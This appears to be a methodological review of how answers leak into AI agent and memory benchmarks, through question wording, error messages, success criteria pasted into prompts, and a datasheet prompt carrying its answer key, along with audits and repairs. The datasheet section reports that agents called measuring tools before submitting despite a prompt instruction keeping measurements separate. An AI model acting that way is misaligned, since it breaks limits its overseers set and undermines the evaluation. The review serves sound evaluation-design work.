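In the clinic task, the agent uses mail, a calendar and a booking portal to arrange an appointment. The portal first shows the location of a session. When the agent moves on to the booking form, the program changes the location without announcing it. The agent can then find the new location by returning to the original page at any time.

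The change happens in every condition, and only the confirmation step differs. With nothing extra on that step, Claude Opus 5 completed 0 of 16 bookings correctly. A reminder to check the session, with a link to its page, raised this to 2 of 16, which could easily be chance. Adding the current location to the reminder and link raised it to 15 of 16. The last two conditions differed on 13 items, all in favour of showing the location, and the difference remains significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper.

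The reminder told the agent what to check and where, but it helped far less than displaying the location itself. In a test of whether agents re-check their information, the displayed location would be a leak, because it supplies what the agent should have looked up. Kadu and colleagues instead used it as the treatment, to find out whether changing the interface could prevent the mistake. They note that displaying the location also saves the agent some steps, which may matter when it has only 48 actions. They also warn against concluding from the failures that the agent refused to use information it had, since nobody had told it that the information had changed.

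In the second task, the agent approves an insurance claim. The correct amount is the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit, which changes after the agent has seen it. In one arm, the agent sees the current policy record again at the approval step. The record includes the new limit but not the amount to approve, so the agent still has to calculate it.

| Model | Nothing extra | Current policy shown |
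|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0/10 | 5/10 |

Sonnet's result is significant in its own planned test but not after correcting for all tests, and Gemini's is not significant in either case. With ten items per model, both results could still reflect a large, real effect.

Opus re-checked the policy without help, although it had failed every clinic booking in the same condition. One possible reason is that the insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contain nothing similar. Kadu and colleagues mention this difference as relevant to how often agents went back to the source. Such a phrase gives an agent a reason to look again without revealing whether anything has changed. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet and Gemini had the same instructions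 and nearly always failed. The two tasks also differ in other ways. Running the clinic task with a similar phrase, such as "at the location listed when you book", would show how much the wording contributes.

Two of the framework's checks would be useful in a prompt-leakage audit. Before any model runs, the researchers run simple scripts through the task, some of them deliberately limited. One script relies on the displayed value and cannot look anything up. If it succeeds in an arm that is supposed to hide the value, the value has leaked somewhere. This check doesn't require a list of forbidden words or a judgment about what counts as a hint, but it finds only leaks the script can use.

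The framework also records what the application sent separately from what the model received. An application can log that it served a page even if the page never reached the model. If a cue never arrived, the results from that arm of the experiment would look like evidence that the cue has no effect. The agent runs under its own restricted user account, and the researchers plant markers to test whether material from the scoring files reaches its input. They cannot reconstruct everything the model provider does to the input.

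### Questions that contain the answer

A question in a memory benchmark can reveal the stored fact it is meant to test. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own benchmark. Their memory system is modelled on the western scrub jay, which returns for stored worms while they are fresh and for stored peanuts once the worms have rotted. The benchmark has 1,320 questions about memories that stay true for different lengths of time, from someone's plan for the day to their occupation.

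One type of question asks whether a memory still holds. In an invented example, the memory is "Maya is working from the north office today" and the question is "Is Maya still working from the north office?" To get full credit, a system has to give the right value and correctly judge whether it is still valid, but the question already contains the value, "north office". Several of the tested systems return the best-matching memory as their answer, and those words would also lead even a basic keyword search to the right one.

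A leak rate averaged over a whole dataset can make a serious fault in one part look minor. The researchers' audit found the answer in 104 of 1,200 questions, or 8.7%. But only a third of the questions asked about validity. If all the leaks were in those questions, as the repair suggests, about a quarter of them were affected.

They repaired the questions in three ways. First, they wrote a new template, "Has {subject}'s {attribute} changed recently?", which for Maya becomes "Has Maya's location changed recently?" It names the kind of fact but not the value, and its wording is the same for valid and expired memories. Second, they added a clause to the instructions for the language model that rewrites the template in more natural English. The clause is headed "FORBIDDEN ANSWER CONTENT" and lists the value the model must not mention. Third, a program searches each rewritten question for that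 value and, if it finds it, uses the plain template instead. After these changes, the audit found no leaks.

The new template probably prevented most of the leaks. It no longer contains the value, so the rewriting model would have little chance of leaking it if the forbidden-content clause did not include it. That clause creates its own risk by putting oracle-only metadata into the prompt of a model that writes part of the test. The final search makes this reasonably safe, and a false alarm does little harm because it only replaces a natural sentence with a stiffer one. But the search catches only exact matches, so a paraphrase of the value would pass.

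The benchmark passed its automatic validation without errors before the audit because the validation did not yet check whether questions contained their answers. Bhandari and colleagues later added that check. They also fixed a less obvious giveaway. In the first version, every memory was still valid at the two shortest delays, so a system could answer correctly by treating recent memories as true. They then added expired memories, which now account for a fifth of the questions at those delays.

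The tag at the end of every memory may still be a cue. It has the form `P{pool_id}-{type_id}{index}`, which gives the search something unique to match. The paper labels its four classes of memory A to D, from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived. If `type_id` is that letter, each tag encodes how quickly its memory goes out of date. The tested systems weren't told what the letters meant, so the tag may not have helped them. An opaque identifier would still have been safer, because checking the prompt for the answer text would never flag the tag.

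Murshed's benchmark left values out of its questions from the start. A typical question is "Which team does S currently play for?", where S stands for a name. Such a question matches the old and new statements about equally well, and a standard similarity search put an outdated one first for 53% of the test questions. The benchmark labels the current value using dates from Wikidata, a public database, not a search system's scores. Using those scores would have favoured systems similar to the one that produced them.

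Even a question that contains no value can make a task too easy if it shares a name with the relevant statements, because the name shows which statements belong together. In the basic version, the question and all the statements use the subject's full name. Returning the newest statement that contains the name gives the current value 99.6% of the time. Murshed therefore made a harder version in which later statements use short forms, such as a surname. The success rate of one memory system, which recognised updates by matching the exact name, fell from 97.2% to 16.9%.

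Removing dates can also make a question ambiguous. In Murshed's questions, "currently" means the end of 2020, when the data stop, but the questions don't include that date. In one run, a memory system using GLM-4.6 added its own knowledge to the store, including a team that the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for after 2020. An answer based on that knowledge would be correct for a later date but wouldn't match the answer key. Adding "as of 2020" to the question would remove the ambiguity without revealing which statement is newer, as long as the statements themselves have no years.

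### Asking about the same change in three ways

A designer can vary what the question gives away and measure the difference. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with 400 conversations in which something a user says makes an earlier statement out of date. In one example, the user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Nobody in the conversation says that the user has stopped cycling. The dataset's rules exclude phrases such as "I no longer", and human experts reviewed every item.

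Each conversation comes with three questions. The first asks whether the user still cycles to work, which points the model to the fact in doubt. The second assumes the user still does and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third asks for help with this week's commute and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg. The researchers asked each question in a separate call, because the first question would reveal which fact to check when answering the others.

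The best model tested answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly. Models often accepted the false assumption in the second kind of question. That wording is a misleading cue that makes the test harder, so a benchmark that used only such questions would underestimate models that do well when asked neutrally.

Direct questions have the opposite weakness. In a further experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave the two small models a medical recommendation with its date and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-8B called all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but this was partly due to a tendency to give that answer, since it also called 39 of the 87 up-to-date recommendations superseded. When the researchers instead had it answer the medical questions, with the instruction to follow the document, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions that it could answer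 correctly unaided.

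## API error messages: answers that reached the comparison group

The designers of a memory benchmark can read every question before the test starts. An agent also reads replies to its own actions, and in a test environment those replies often come from a program that has access to the right answer. In June 2026, Canedo and Chethan, of Siemens, published an experiment on such replies, comparing error messages from an API (an interface through which one program requests work from another) to find which kind best helps an agent correct a rejected request. In an early version, the corrections also reached agents that were supposed to work them out themselves.

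### Three replies to the same mistake

The agents used an API that adapts recipes to a diet, a cuisine or a number of servings. Its validator, the part that checks requests, enforces rules that a model is unlikely to guess, such as a list of approved flour brands for people with coeliac disease. The reply to a rejected request depends on the arm. For a French recipe that contains coconut milk, the three replies look roughly like this:

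```
Traditional:  recipe validation failed

Verbose:      coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine

Reflective:   the verbose message, plus
              type: REPLACE_INCOMPATIBLE_INGREDIENT
              replacement: regular milk or cream
```

The validator applies the same rules in every arm. A simple program passes the validator's reply to the model and lets it retry up to five times. In the reflective arm, the program also merges the suggested values into the next request. The main comparison is between the reflective and verbose arms, while the traditional arm shows how well a model does with almost no help.

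The ten tasks include replacing ingredients that break a cuisine's rules, naming certified brands, and scaling quantities by awkward ratios such as 1.625. One task combines three faults. The paper lists eleven tasks, but its totals fit ten, apparently without one about sourdough. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini each tried every task three times in every arm, for 30 attempts per model in each arm.

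### How the corrections leaked

In the early version, the verbose and reflective arms roughly tied. Canedo and Chethan traced this to the validator's plain-English messages, which contained the literal fix. In the coeliac task, for example, the message named an approved flour, information that only the reflective arm should have had. Because both arms had the same information in different formats, the comparison could not show any benefit from supplying it. The new message, "a specific certified gluten-free flour brand is required", describes the fault without giving the fix.

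The researchers expected the gap to widen once they removed the answers from the error messages. It didn't, because the script that ran the experiment was also pasting each task's description and success criteria into the prompt. The researchers had written the criteria as notes to themselves, such as "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream", so agents in every arm still saw the answers before their first request.

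A leak that reaches every arm helps the weaker arms most. In the final results, Haiku succeeded in 96.7% of its reflective attempts and 10% of its traditional ones, so giving it the answers could raise its reflective success rate by at most 3.3 percentage points and its traditional rate by up to 90.

The paper has no table of results from before the repairs, so readers can't tell how much each leak contributed. It does report that the traditional and reflective arms both reached 93% on simple tasks. An early probe, in which the two arms were nearly equal, led the authors to concentrate on tasks with rules that models can't guess. They don't count the probe as evidence, because it came before the audit and the error text may have contained the answer.

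### Results after the repairs

| Model | Traditional | Verbose | Reflective | Reflective minus verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% | 36.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% | 40.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 points |

If the verbose and reflective replies worked equally well, chance would produce gaps as large as those for the two Claude models in about one in 900 and one in 450 experiments. It would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o mini's more than four times in ten, so that gap is not significant. Its 95% interval runs from about 12 points in favour of the verbose replies to about 38 in favour of the reflective ones, which is consistent with no effect or with one as large as Haiku's. These calculations treat the 30 attempts as independent, but they are three runs of ten tasks, so the evidence is somewhat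 weaker than it looks.

The traditional arm provides a rough check on the repairs. It failed all nine attempts (three per model) on each scaling task, the combined task, and a task where the agent has to correct the flour and then the oats. If the prompts had still contained those answers, some attempts would probably have succeeded. On the task with a single flour brand, the traditional arm succeeded three times. Canedo and Chethan think the models sometimes guessed a familiar brand, which is plausible, but a remaining leak would produce the same scores.

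### Structure or content

The repaired arms differ in two respects. The reflective reply has typed fields, and it also contains the fix, which the verbose reply now lacks. The 36.7 points could come from either difference, although the paper's title credits the improvement to structure and the authors describe the verbose arm as a way to isolate its effect.

To measure the effect of the format alone, both replies would have to contain the fix, one as a sentence and the other as structured fields. The leaky version of the verbose arm was close to this. It roughly tied with the reflective arm, which may mean that the format adds little once the agent knows what to change, but the success criteria were in every prompt at the time and could have caused the tie by themselves. The brand name in the error message is therefore a leak when the test is whether supplying the fix helps, but not when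 the test is how to present the fix, because both replies must then contain it.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how five newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, recovered from failed tool calls. When an agent lacked a permission, it recovered in none of the trials where the error message stated only the cause. Adding a plain sentence that named the login tool to call raised recovery to 53%.

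Presentation can also matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models the same note about a failed call, but varied where it appeared in the conversation and whether the failed call stayed visible. Some Llama models often stopped when the failed call had been removed, but not when it stayed and the note followed as a new user message. The note's wording was identical, so this difference can't come from extra information. Adding a fourth arm to the recipe test, with the fix in plain English, would allow the same kind of comparison.

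### A scan that fails the build

To catch both kinds of leak, Canedo and Chethan wrote a static check that runs before the evaluation:

```
forbidden = replacement ingredients and approved brands
                (read from the validator's own data)
          + hand-picked phrases, such as "1.625" or "11 eggs"

for every task, for every field the model reads:
    if the field contains a forbidden string:
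        report the leak and exit with an error
```

They recommend running the scan in continuous integration, which tests a project automatically whenever its code changes. The error makes the build fail, so nobody can accidentally start the evaluation with a known leak. Taking the values from the validator is a good idea because the same data determines which answers pass. If someone adds an approved brand, the scan will look for it too, without a second list to maintain. The hand-picked phrases cover hints that aren't in the validator's data, such as a worked example in a task description.

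Someone also has to tell the script which fields the model reads. The success criteria leaked because the researchers thought of them as notes rather than as part of the prompt, and they would have left them off a list of fields for the same reason. Scanning the rendered prompts, as Weng and colleagues did with their 85 prompts, avoids this problem.

Error messages are harder to scan because parts of them exist only after a request fails. A message about scaling, for example, includes the amount the agent sent. An auditor can trigger each error on purpose and scan the reply. The scan has to skip the structured suggestions in the reflective arm, which are supposed to contain the fix, so it can't detect whether they contain more help than intended.

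Another option is to filter the feedback itself. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tests agents over repeated trials and uses a simulated shop called WebShop, whose final feedback includes private fields for the target and the reward details. The benchmark deletes these fields before storing the feedback for later trials. This works well when the answer has its own field, but it would not have removed a brand name from the middle of an error message.

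A list of forbidden strings is even less useful when a language model writes the replies. *IDRBench* (2026) uses a model to play the user who gives feedback to a research agent. This model can see private information about the task, and it is meant to clarify what the user wants without supplying facts for the report. The researchers checked the replies for text copied from the matching reports and found that the longest shared run averaged only 4.62 words. They also had GPT-5.5 classify every reply, and it labeled 2.09% as containing information about the subject. The second check can catch paraphrases that the first would miss, but its accuracy depends on GPT-5.5's judgment.

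### A second API, with the authors' own rules

Canedo and Chethan repeated the experiment on Acme, a fictitious billing API that handles refunds and payment disputes. Its rules cap refunds and require approval tokens, among other things. They ran the same audit script on its error messages and task prompts before collecting the results. Across the three models, with 90 attempts per arm, the success rates were 45.6% in the traditional arm, 47.8% in the verbose arm and 100% in the reflective arm. GPT-4o mini, which had shown no significant benefit on recipes, also succeeded every time with the structured suggestions.

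The authors warn against reading too much into the 100% result. They wrote the billing rules and designed the method under test, and they acknowledge that the suggestions come very close to an answer key. They may also have chosen rules that break down unusually neatly into fixes. They therefore treat Acme as a check that the pattern carries over to another kind of API, and consider the recipe results more credible because one of the three models showed no clear effect. That mixed result makes it less likely that the authors tuned the test until everything worked, but it can't rule out a flaw that affected only the Claude models.

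The verbose arm's result on Acme matters as much as the 100%. On recipes, plain-English explanations had raised success by 30 to 50 points over the generic message. On Acme they added 2.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The billing messages may have omitted information the agent needed. If a refund needs an approval token and only the suggestion contains it, even a perfect explanation of the fault can leave the agent unable to correct it. In that case the experiment would measure whether an agent can use a value that the other agents never received.

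Testing an API that somebody else wrote would be more convincing. The paper proposes adding structured suggestions to existing error messages, such as those GitHub returns when a project's rules block a change.

### Where a diagnosis becomes an answer

Even after the audit, the verbose messages narrow the model's search. For example, "Coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine" identifies the ingredient to replace and the cuisine to match. Canedo and Chethan consider this a fair baseline because an accurate error message has to describe the error, but they admit that they chose how much it reveals. A bare code such as `INCOMPATIBLE_INGREDIENT` would widen the gap between the comparison group and the reflective arm, while "a traditional French dairy substitute is required" would narrow it. The audit script would probably accept all three wordings because none gives the literal replacement.

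The tasks show how much depends on this choice. In the following table, each task contributes nine attempts per arm.

| Task | Verbose | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Certified flour brand | 1/9 | 9/9 |
| Coconut milk in a French recipe | 6/9 | 9/9 |
| Baking powder in a meringue | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| Three scaling tasks together | 21/27 | 20/27 |

In the meringue task, the message explains that a meringue should not contain a chemical leavener like baking powder, so the model can solve the problem by removing the baking powder. In the scaling tasks, the message gives the current amount and the ratio, and the model only has to multiply. In the flour task, the model has to produce a particular brand name that the message doesn't include. Structured suggestions would have shown no advantage on a test made up of scaling tasks and a huge one on a test made up of brand names. The overall gap of 37 or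 40 points for the Claude models is an average over this mix of tasks.

More detail doesn't always make the control stronger. Xu and Wu also tested a rate limit, where a service refuses a call because it has received too many. The fix was to call again. The five models recovered in 59% of trials on average when the message was "Operation failed." but in 5% when it gave the cause, apparently because they took the limit as a reason to stop. Naming the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%, so the same treatment adds 29 points over the vaguer control and 83 over the more informative one.

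A designer can make the choice less arbitrary by copying messages from real software. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers that give agents access to tools. Nearly all stated the cause, and 949 also gave the caller a next step. Most real messages therefore resemble the verbose arm, but about a third go further, and a test that reflects current practice would include some of those. For one of its two sets of tasks, Gumaan (2026), *Feedback That Backfires*, used real output from a programming-language interpreter, so the experimenter did not choose the wording. Real messages can also contain the fix, like the Python error that names the missing `currency` argument. A designer who keeps such messages should count them and report their results separately.

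### Checking before the results are in

Canedo and Chethan looked for a leak because the reflective arm had not won, and they looked again because their first fix had not widened the gap. If the script had pasted the success criteria only into the reflective arm's prompts, that arm would have won by a wide margin, as they expected, and they would have seen no reason in the scores to search.

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, measured this tendency in a randomized experiment. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank analysed data from an invented teaching programme, in which a test score of 99 meant a missing score. The instructions cited earlier studies that led them to expect that the programme had helped. The correct estimate was about zero, but anyone who forgot to remove the 99s found a clear effect, positive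 in some versions of the data and negative in others. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it produced the unexpected, negative result. The difference is modest, but it consistently favours expected results, so it can bias a whole body of research even if everyone is honest.

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a similar habit among physicists, who compare a result with accepted theory, search for bugs if the two disagree, and stop searching once they agree. The bugs they find may all be real, as both leaks in the recipe test were, but when they stop searching depends on the result. A researcher who keeps removing hints from the control arm until the expected gap appears has the same problem, especially when the line between a hint and an honest diagnosis is a matter of choice.

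Physicists address this problem with blind analysis, which means settling the method before anyone sees the answer. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman) describes the KTeV experiment, whose software added a secret random number to the result and could also reverse its sign. The team could refine the analysis without knowing whether a change moved the result towards the value they expected. They revealed the real result to themselves only a week before announcing it. In 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method in other sciences (Stanford News, 2015).

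*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that blind analysis can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and may address a problem that doesn't exist. The first objection is partly right here, because the tie between the arms was a useful warning that a team would have missed if it had refused to look at any results. But most of a prompt audit doesn't require results. The task text and error messages exist before the tested model has answered anything, so an auditor can scan them, read them and settle the wording of every arm without knowing which arm will win.

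A small trial run can reveal faults that reading misses. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe an experiment in which a model proposed rules for assigning tasks to workers. In a trial, every rule got the same score. The scoring program was altering the shared test data each time it ran, so each rule affected the data for the next. The program never crashed and its numbers looked plausible, and they note that only careful review or a lucky symptom in a trial would have exposed the fault. Because they always discard trial results, they could repair the program before the experiment without deciding which data to keep.

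A leak may still turn up after the main run. For repairs made that late, Chen and colleagues propose publishing a check that lets readers confirm the retained data are sound. In another of their experiments, the program crashed after writing 37 pairs of test cases because it had not applied a planned rule to one case in each pair. They kept the 37 pairs because anyone can rerun a short program to confirm that each pair satisfies the rule. After a prompt leak, a similar check could show which rendered prompts never contained the leaked text, and the researchers would then have to rerun the others.

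## Datasheet extraction: a prompt that contained the answer key

*Fidelity Is Not Enough*, by Qing Ye and Meng-Hsuan Lin of the chipmaker Infineon, describes a benchmark for agents that look up values in datasheets, the documents in which manufacturers specify electronic components. Late in development, a code review found that the prompt contained the correct value, the page it came from and the rules for scoring it. The unexpected tie in the recipe test gave its designers a reason to look for leaks, but Ye and Lin had no such warning, because capable models should do well at datasheet lookup and high scores would not have looked suspicious.

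### Twenty-five values to look up

Each of the 25 items, which the paper calls claims, is one quantity the agent must find in the datasheet of a barometer, a light sensor or a current sensor. One example is the current sensor's maximum supply current. The agent can open the datasheet, read a section, extract a table, search the text or inspect a page. It then submits a value with its unit, a quotation from the datasheet and a confidence score.

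A program scores fidelity, meaning agreement with the datasheet. A submission passes if it contains every string on a short list, usually the number and the unit, and the agent's confidence reaches a minimum, 0.7 for most claims. A causal chamber, an automated laboratory rig with the same sensors, can separately test whether some of the manufacturer's figures hold. Its tests were conclusive for only two of the 25 claims, so nearly all the results concern how well agents read the datasheet.

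In the final results, which used repaired prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each passed all 25 claims in all three repeats. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, passed 57 of 75 attempts, and 17 of its 18 failures were runs that timed out or ended without a submission. Since Claude and GPT-5.1 could do the whole task without the leaked answers, the leak could not have raised their scores. Comparing scores before and after a repair is therefore a poor way to tell whether a test leaked.

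### How the key got into the message

The program that built the prompt converted the entire claim record to text and put it in the agent's message. The record included the value, the source page, the exact passage from the datasheet, the strings the answer had to contain and the permitted error. The agent could copy the answer and see how leniently it would be scored.

The answers also leaked through a description field, which belonged in the prompt because it explained which quantity the claim was about. The curators had paraphrased the datasheet in this field, and most of the descriptions included the numeric answer. Several also gave the page. Like the success criteria that Canedo and Chethan found in their prompts, the descriptions were written by people who already knew the answer.

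The leak may help explain the failure that Ye and Lin set out to study. During development, a Qwen model passed every claim without opening a datasheet. The researchers traced this to a setting that forced the model's output into the answer format, which blocked the text that begins a tool call. The scores were perfect, and the failure was visible only in a log of tool calls.

The setting explains why Qwen didn't read the documents, but not how it got the values right. According to the paper's notes on its development runs, the runs without tool calls came before the repair, when the answers were still in the prompt. Ye and Lin later ran all three models with no document tools, so any correct answer had to come from memory or the prompt.

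| Model, without the datasheet | Runs completed | Answers given | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 5 | 0 |

Qwen recalled none of the values. The comparison with the earlier runs is loose, because those runs used the previous version of the model and the scoring here covered only the model's quotation. Even so, the 25 correct values more likely came from the prompt than from memory. The paper describes the source text in Qwen's early answers as fabricated, which fits this explanation less well, because the real passage was in the leaked record and the model could have copied it.

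The low totals are also a rough check on the repair, like the traditional arm's failures in the recipe test. Claude's seven correct answers all came with invented quotations. Six concerned the barometer, the best documented of the three components, and none concerned the current sensor, a discontinued part that Ye and Lin had chosen because it was unlikely to appear much in training data. This distribution suggests that Claude relied on memory rather than on a hint left in the prompt.

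### Permitted fields and forbidden fields

Ye and Lin replaced the program's copy of the whole record with an allowlist projection, which sends only the fields needed to identify the quantity. A blocklist would have been a smaller change, since it names the fields to remove and sends the rest. The record below, for an invented pressure sensor, shows why the allowlist is safer:

```
question:      largest current the sensor draws
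unit:          microamps
conditions:    3.3 V supply
description:   current drawn while taking a reading
value:         12
source_page:   8
must_contain:  "12", "µA"
tolerance:     0.5
```

The blocklist removes the last four fields, and the allowlist keeps the first four. Both produce the same prompt from this record until somebody edits it.

| Edit to the record | With the blocklist | With the allowlist |
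|---|---|---|
| New field: `reviewer_note: page 8 gives 12, not 15` | The answer enters the prompt | The note stays out |
| `value` renamed `expected_value` | The answer enters the prompt | The answer stays out |
| New field the question needs: `mode: low power` | The mode enters the prompt | The mode is missing |
| `description` now ends "about 12 µA" | The answer enters the prompt | The answer enters the prompt |

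People forget to update lists, and an omission from an allowlist is usually easier to notice than one from a blocklist. If nobody adds `mode` to the allowlist, the question becomes ambiguous and some answers fail, which gives the designer a reason to investigate. Leaving `reviewer_note` off the blocklist raises the scores, so the test seems to be working. Designers of secure computer systems have granted access by explicit permission since the 1970s for the same reason. Users soon complain about a mistaken refusal, while mistaken access can go unnoticed for years. Even with an allowlist, a designer who expects low scores may blame the model for a question that lacks a necessary detail.

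The list also has to specify the individual fields inside compound fields. If `conditions` is a record and the program copies all of it, anything someone later adds to `conditions` enters the prompt. In the datasheet benchmark, the conditions listed for a claim mixed settings for the laboratory rig with conditions from the datasheet, without marking which were which.

Some projects separate the answers from the visible content in the stored file. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), which tests whether misleading charts cause agents to choose the wrong action on a web page, divides each task file into a visible block, with the page title, instructions and action options, and a hidden scoring block, with the correct value and expected action. Anyone who adds a field has to choose its block while they still remember what the field is for. But a language model turns each file into the web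 pages that the agent sees, and it is instructed not to change the hidden scoring. This suggests that the model can read the hidden block. If it can, the finished pages also need to be checked for leaked answers.

Rearranging the fields could not have fixed the descriptions that leaked, so Ye and Lin rewrote them. They also restated a claim in which an operating condition happened to equal the answer. The condition was true and belonged in the prompt, but an agent could have given the right number by repeating it. With only 25 records, a person can check for such coincidences in an afternoon by reading every permitted field.

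The project had two programs for building prompts, and the repair made both use the same function. Otherwise, a later change could have restored the leak in one program but not the other. Two such programs can easily become inconsistent. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a project that tested whether changing the format of test questions affected the results. That project had an old function for laying out multiple-choice prompts and a newer one that the scoring program used. In the newer function, every format change to the multiple-choice questions silently did nothing, so testing one function gave no assurance about the other.

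Finally, Ye and Lin wrote 12 regression tests, which check after each code change that the prompt still obeys the rule. An effective test fills every unlisted field with a distinctive nonsense word and searches the rendered prompt for it. Unlike a search for an ordinary value such as "12", this search produces no false alarms.

### What a rerun could not repair

Ye and Lin reran every test with the new prompts on 18 May 2026, and again two days later after correcting how the program communicated with one of the model providers. The reruns replaced the answers, but Ye and Lin had made most of the decisions about the test itself while the prompt was leaking. A designer might, for example, lower the minimum confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 after seeing that successful runs usually report about 0.65. If those runs succeeded by copying the answer, the lower minimum is a result of the leak, and it still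 applies after clean runs replace the old ones.

They used the project's saved history, rather than their memories, to date each decision.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Relative to the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, their values and conditions | 5–12 May | Before |
| Strings an answer must contain | 5–12 May | Before |
| Minimum confidence | 5–12 May | Before |
| Rules for classifying failed runs | 6 May | Before |
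| **Repair of the prompt** | **18 May** | |
| Rules for detecting answers given without reading | 22 May | After |
| Stricter version of those detection rules | 5 June | After |
| Measuring tools withheld until submission | 5 June | After |

The detection rules came after the repair. They are also hard to fit to leaked answers, because they check only which tools an agent called, not the value it gave. The decisions that determine whether an answer passes all came before the repair, so each needed other evidence that the leak had not influenced it.

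Ye and Lin set the minimum confidence at 0.7 for 22 claims and 0.6 for the other three. In the 74 submissions they had stored from one repeat of the test, the agents' confidence typically exceeded the minimum by 0.27, and the minimum decided the outcome only once. Nobody needed to tune a threshold that low to let particular answers through, but it also barely tested the answers.

For the required strings, a second annotator worked out from the datasheets what each answer should contain. The annotator had not helped write the original lists and had seen neither those lists nor any model's answers. If runs with the leak had pushed the original lists towards what the models wrote, the second annotator's lists should have been different.

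The annotator answered 23 of the 25 claims. Of those answers, 15 matched the original numbers exactly and six differed only in notation, such as "min 1.7" for "1.7". Another gave the same pressure in a different unit, 100 pascals instead of 1 hectopascal. In the last, the annotator wrote 125 where the datasheet gives 160, apparently copying a figure that belongs to a different claim. The annotator overlooked one of the two unanswered claims. The other revealed an error in the benchmark, which recorded a supply of 3.0 volts for a quantity that the datasheet specifies at 1.8 volts.

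This is good evidence that the required numbers come from the datasheets. The evidence on units is weaker, because the annotator often required more than the benchmark did, for example "Pa RMS" where the benchmark accepts "Pa". Some of the benchmark's strings are a single character, such as "s", which almost any text contains. To find out how often such loose strings let a wrong answer through, Ye and Lin scored claims against submissions for different claims. Of 600 mismatched pairs for each model, 13 passed for Claude and 17 for GPT-5.1. They also rescored the stored submissions by comparing numbers instead of searching for strings, and no model's total changed, so the loose strings do not explain the high scores.

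The annotator's guide for the blind check also leaked answers. An early version gave away four, which Ye and Lin removed before the work began. The version they sent out still used "1.7" to show how to write a number, and 1.7 is one of the required values for the barometer's supply voltage. They noticed this only when preparing the material for publication. The annotator probably took the number from the datasheet, since the guide said to write "1.7" rather than "min 1.7" and the annotator wrote "min 1.7". A guide for a human annotator needs the same audit as a prompt, and an example from an invented component would have been safer.

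The annotator was also supposed to set a new minimum confidence for each claim, but the instructions were ambiguous. The annotator took the field to mean confidence in their own reading and entered 1.0 for 19 claims, a threshold that no model's submission had ever reached. Ye and Lin report that this half of the exercise was lost. A trial with two or three claims would probably have revealed the misunderstanding.

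It remains unclear whether runs with the leak influenced which claims went into the benchmark. The annotator's exercise couldn't settle this because it covered only the 25 claims already included, and Ye and Lin kept no record of the candidates they rejected. They later wrote 12 claims about a fourth component, a motor driver, and both Claude and GPT-5.1 passed all 12. This is also weak evidence, because Ye and Lin had already seen the models copy some of the same figures when that datasheet served as a decoy in another experiment, and they again kept no list of rejected candidates.

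A leak can also hide mistakes in the answer key. After models gave answers that differed from the key, Ye and Lin found that three of the five answers for the current sensor were wrong. The datasheet gives a maximum supply current of 6 milliamps, but a curator had entered 7.5, a start-up current listed under another symbol. Ye and Lin confirmed each correction in the datasheet rather than relying on the models' answers. The dates suggest that the prompts still contained the wrong values at the time. If so, the models took their answers from the datasheet even though the prompt contained different ones. But a model that copied a wrong value from the prompt would have passed, and nobody would have had a reason to check that value. Ye and Lin acknowledge that they would not have found an error that the models happened to reproduce.

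### Measuring tools that unlock after submission

At first, agents could use the laboratory rig's tools from the start of a run. Only an instruction in the prompt kept the measurements separate from the value agents were supposed to take from the datasheet. Ye and Lin checked the logs and found that agents had called a measuring tool before submitting an answer in 80% of Claude's runs, all of GPT-5.1's, and 92% of those reported for Qwen.

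They changed the program to enforce the order instead of relying on the agent's cooperation. At first, the agent has only the document tools and a tool for submitting its answer. Submitting fixes the answer and unlocks five measuring tools, which the agent can use to predict what the rig will find. That prediction doesn't count towards the score. Since the change, no agent has been able to take a measurement before answering.

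Scores for Claude and GPT-5.1 stayed the same, which is not surprising, because a measurement could seldom have supplied the answer. For instance, the barometers in the rig read about 945 hectopascals, which doesn't reveal the lowest and highest pressures the manufacturer allows. An early tool call also doesn't prove that the agent used the result. But while the tools were available, ruling out their influence meant going through the logs and judging what the agent had done with each measurement, which is unnecessary when the tools are withheld.

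The Qwen results lack this protection. Before Ye and Lin could rerun that model, its host changed the serving software, and the model stopped producing proper tool calls when a tool's description was long. They checked the new order on a sample of Qwen runs and found no early measurements, but the published scores come from the old order.

*SWE-bench Science* (2026), which tests coding agents on scientific software, also withholds its private tests until the agent has submitted its changes. The evaluator then loads them in a separate container, an isolated environment that the agent never enters. An agent that can run commands needs this stronger separation because it might find files that aren't mentioned in any of its tools. The datasheet agent can act only through the tools on its list, so removing a tool from the list is enough. In both cases the first submission must be final, because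 withholding the measurements or private tests is useless if the agent can revise its answer after seeing them.

### Fields that are true, useful and too close to the answer

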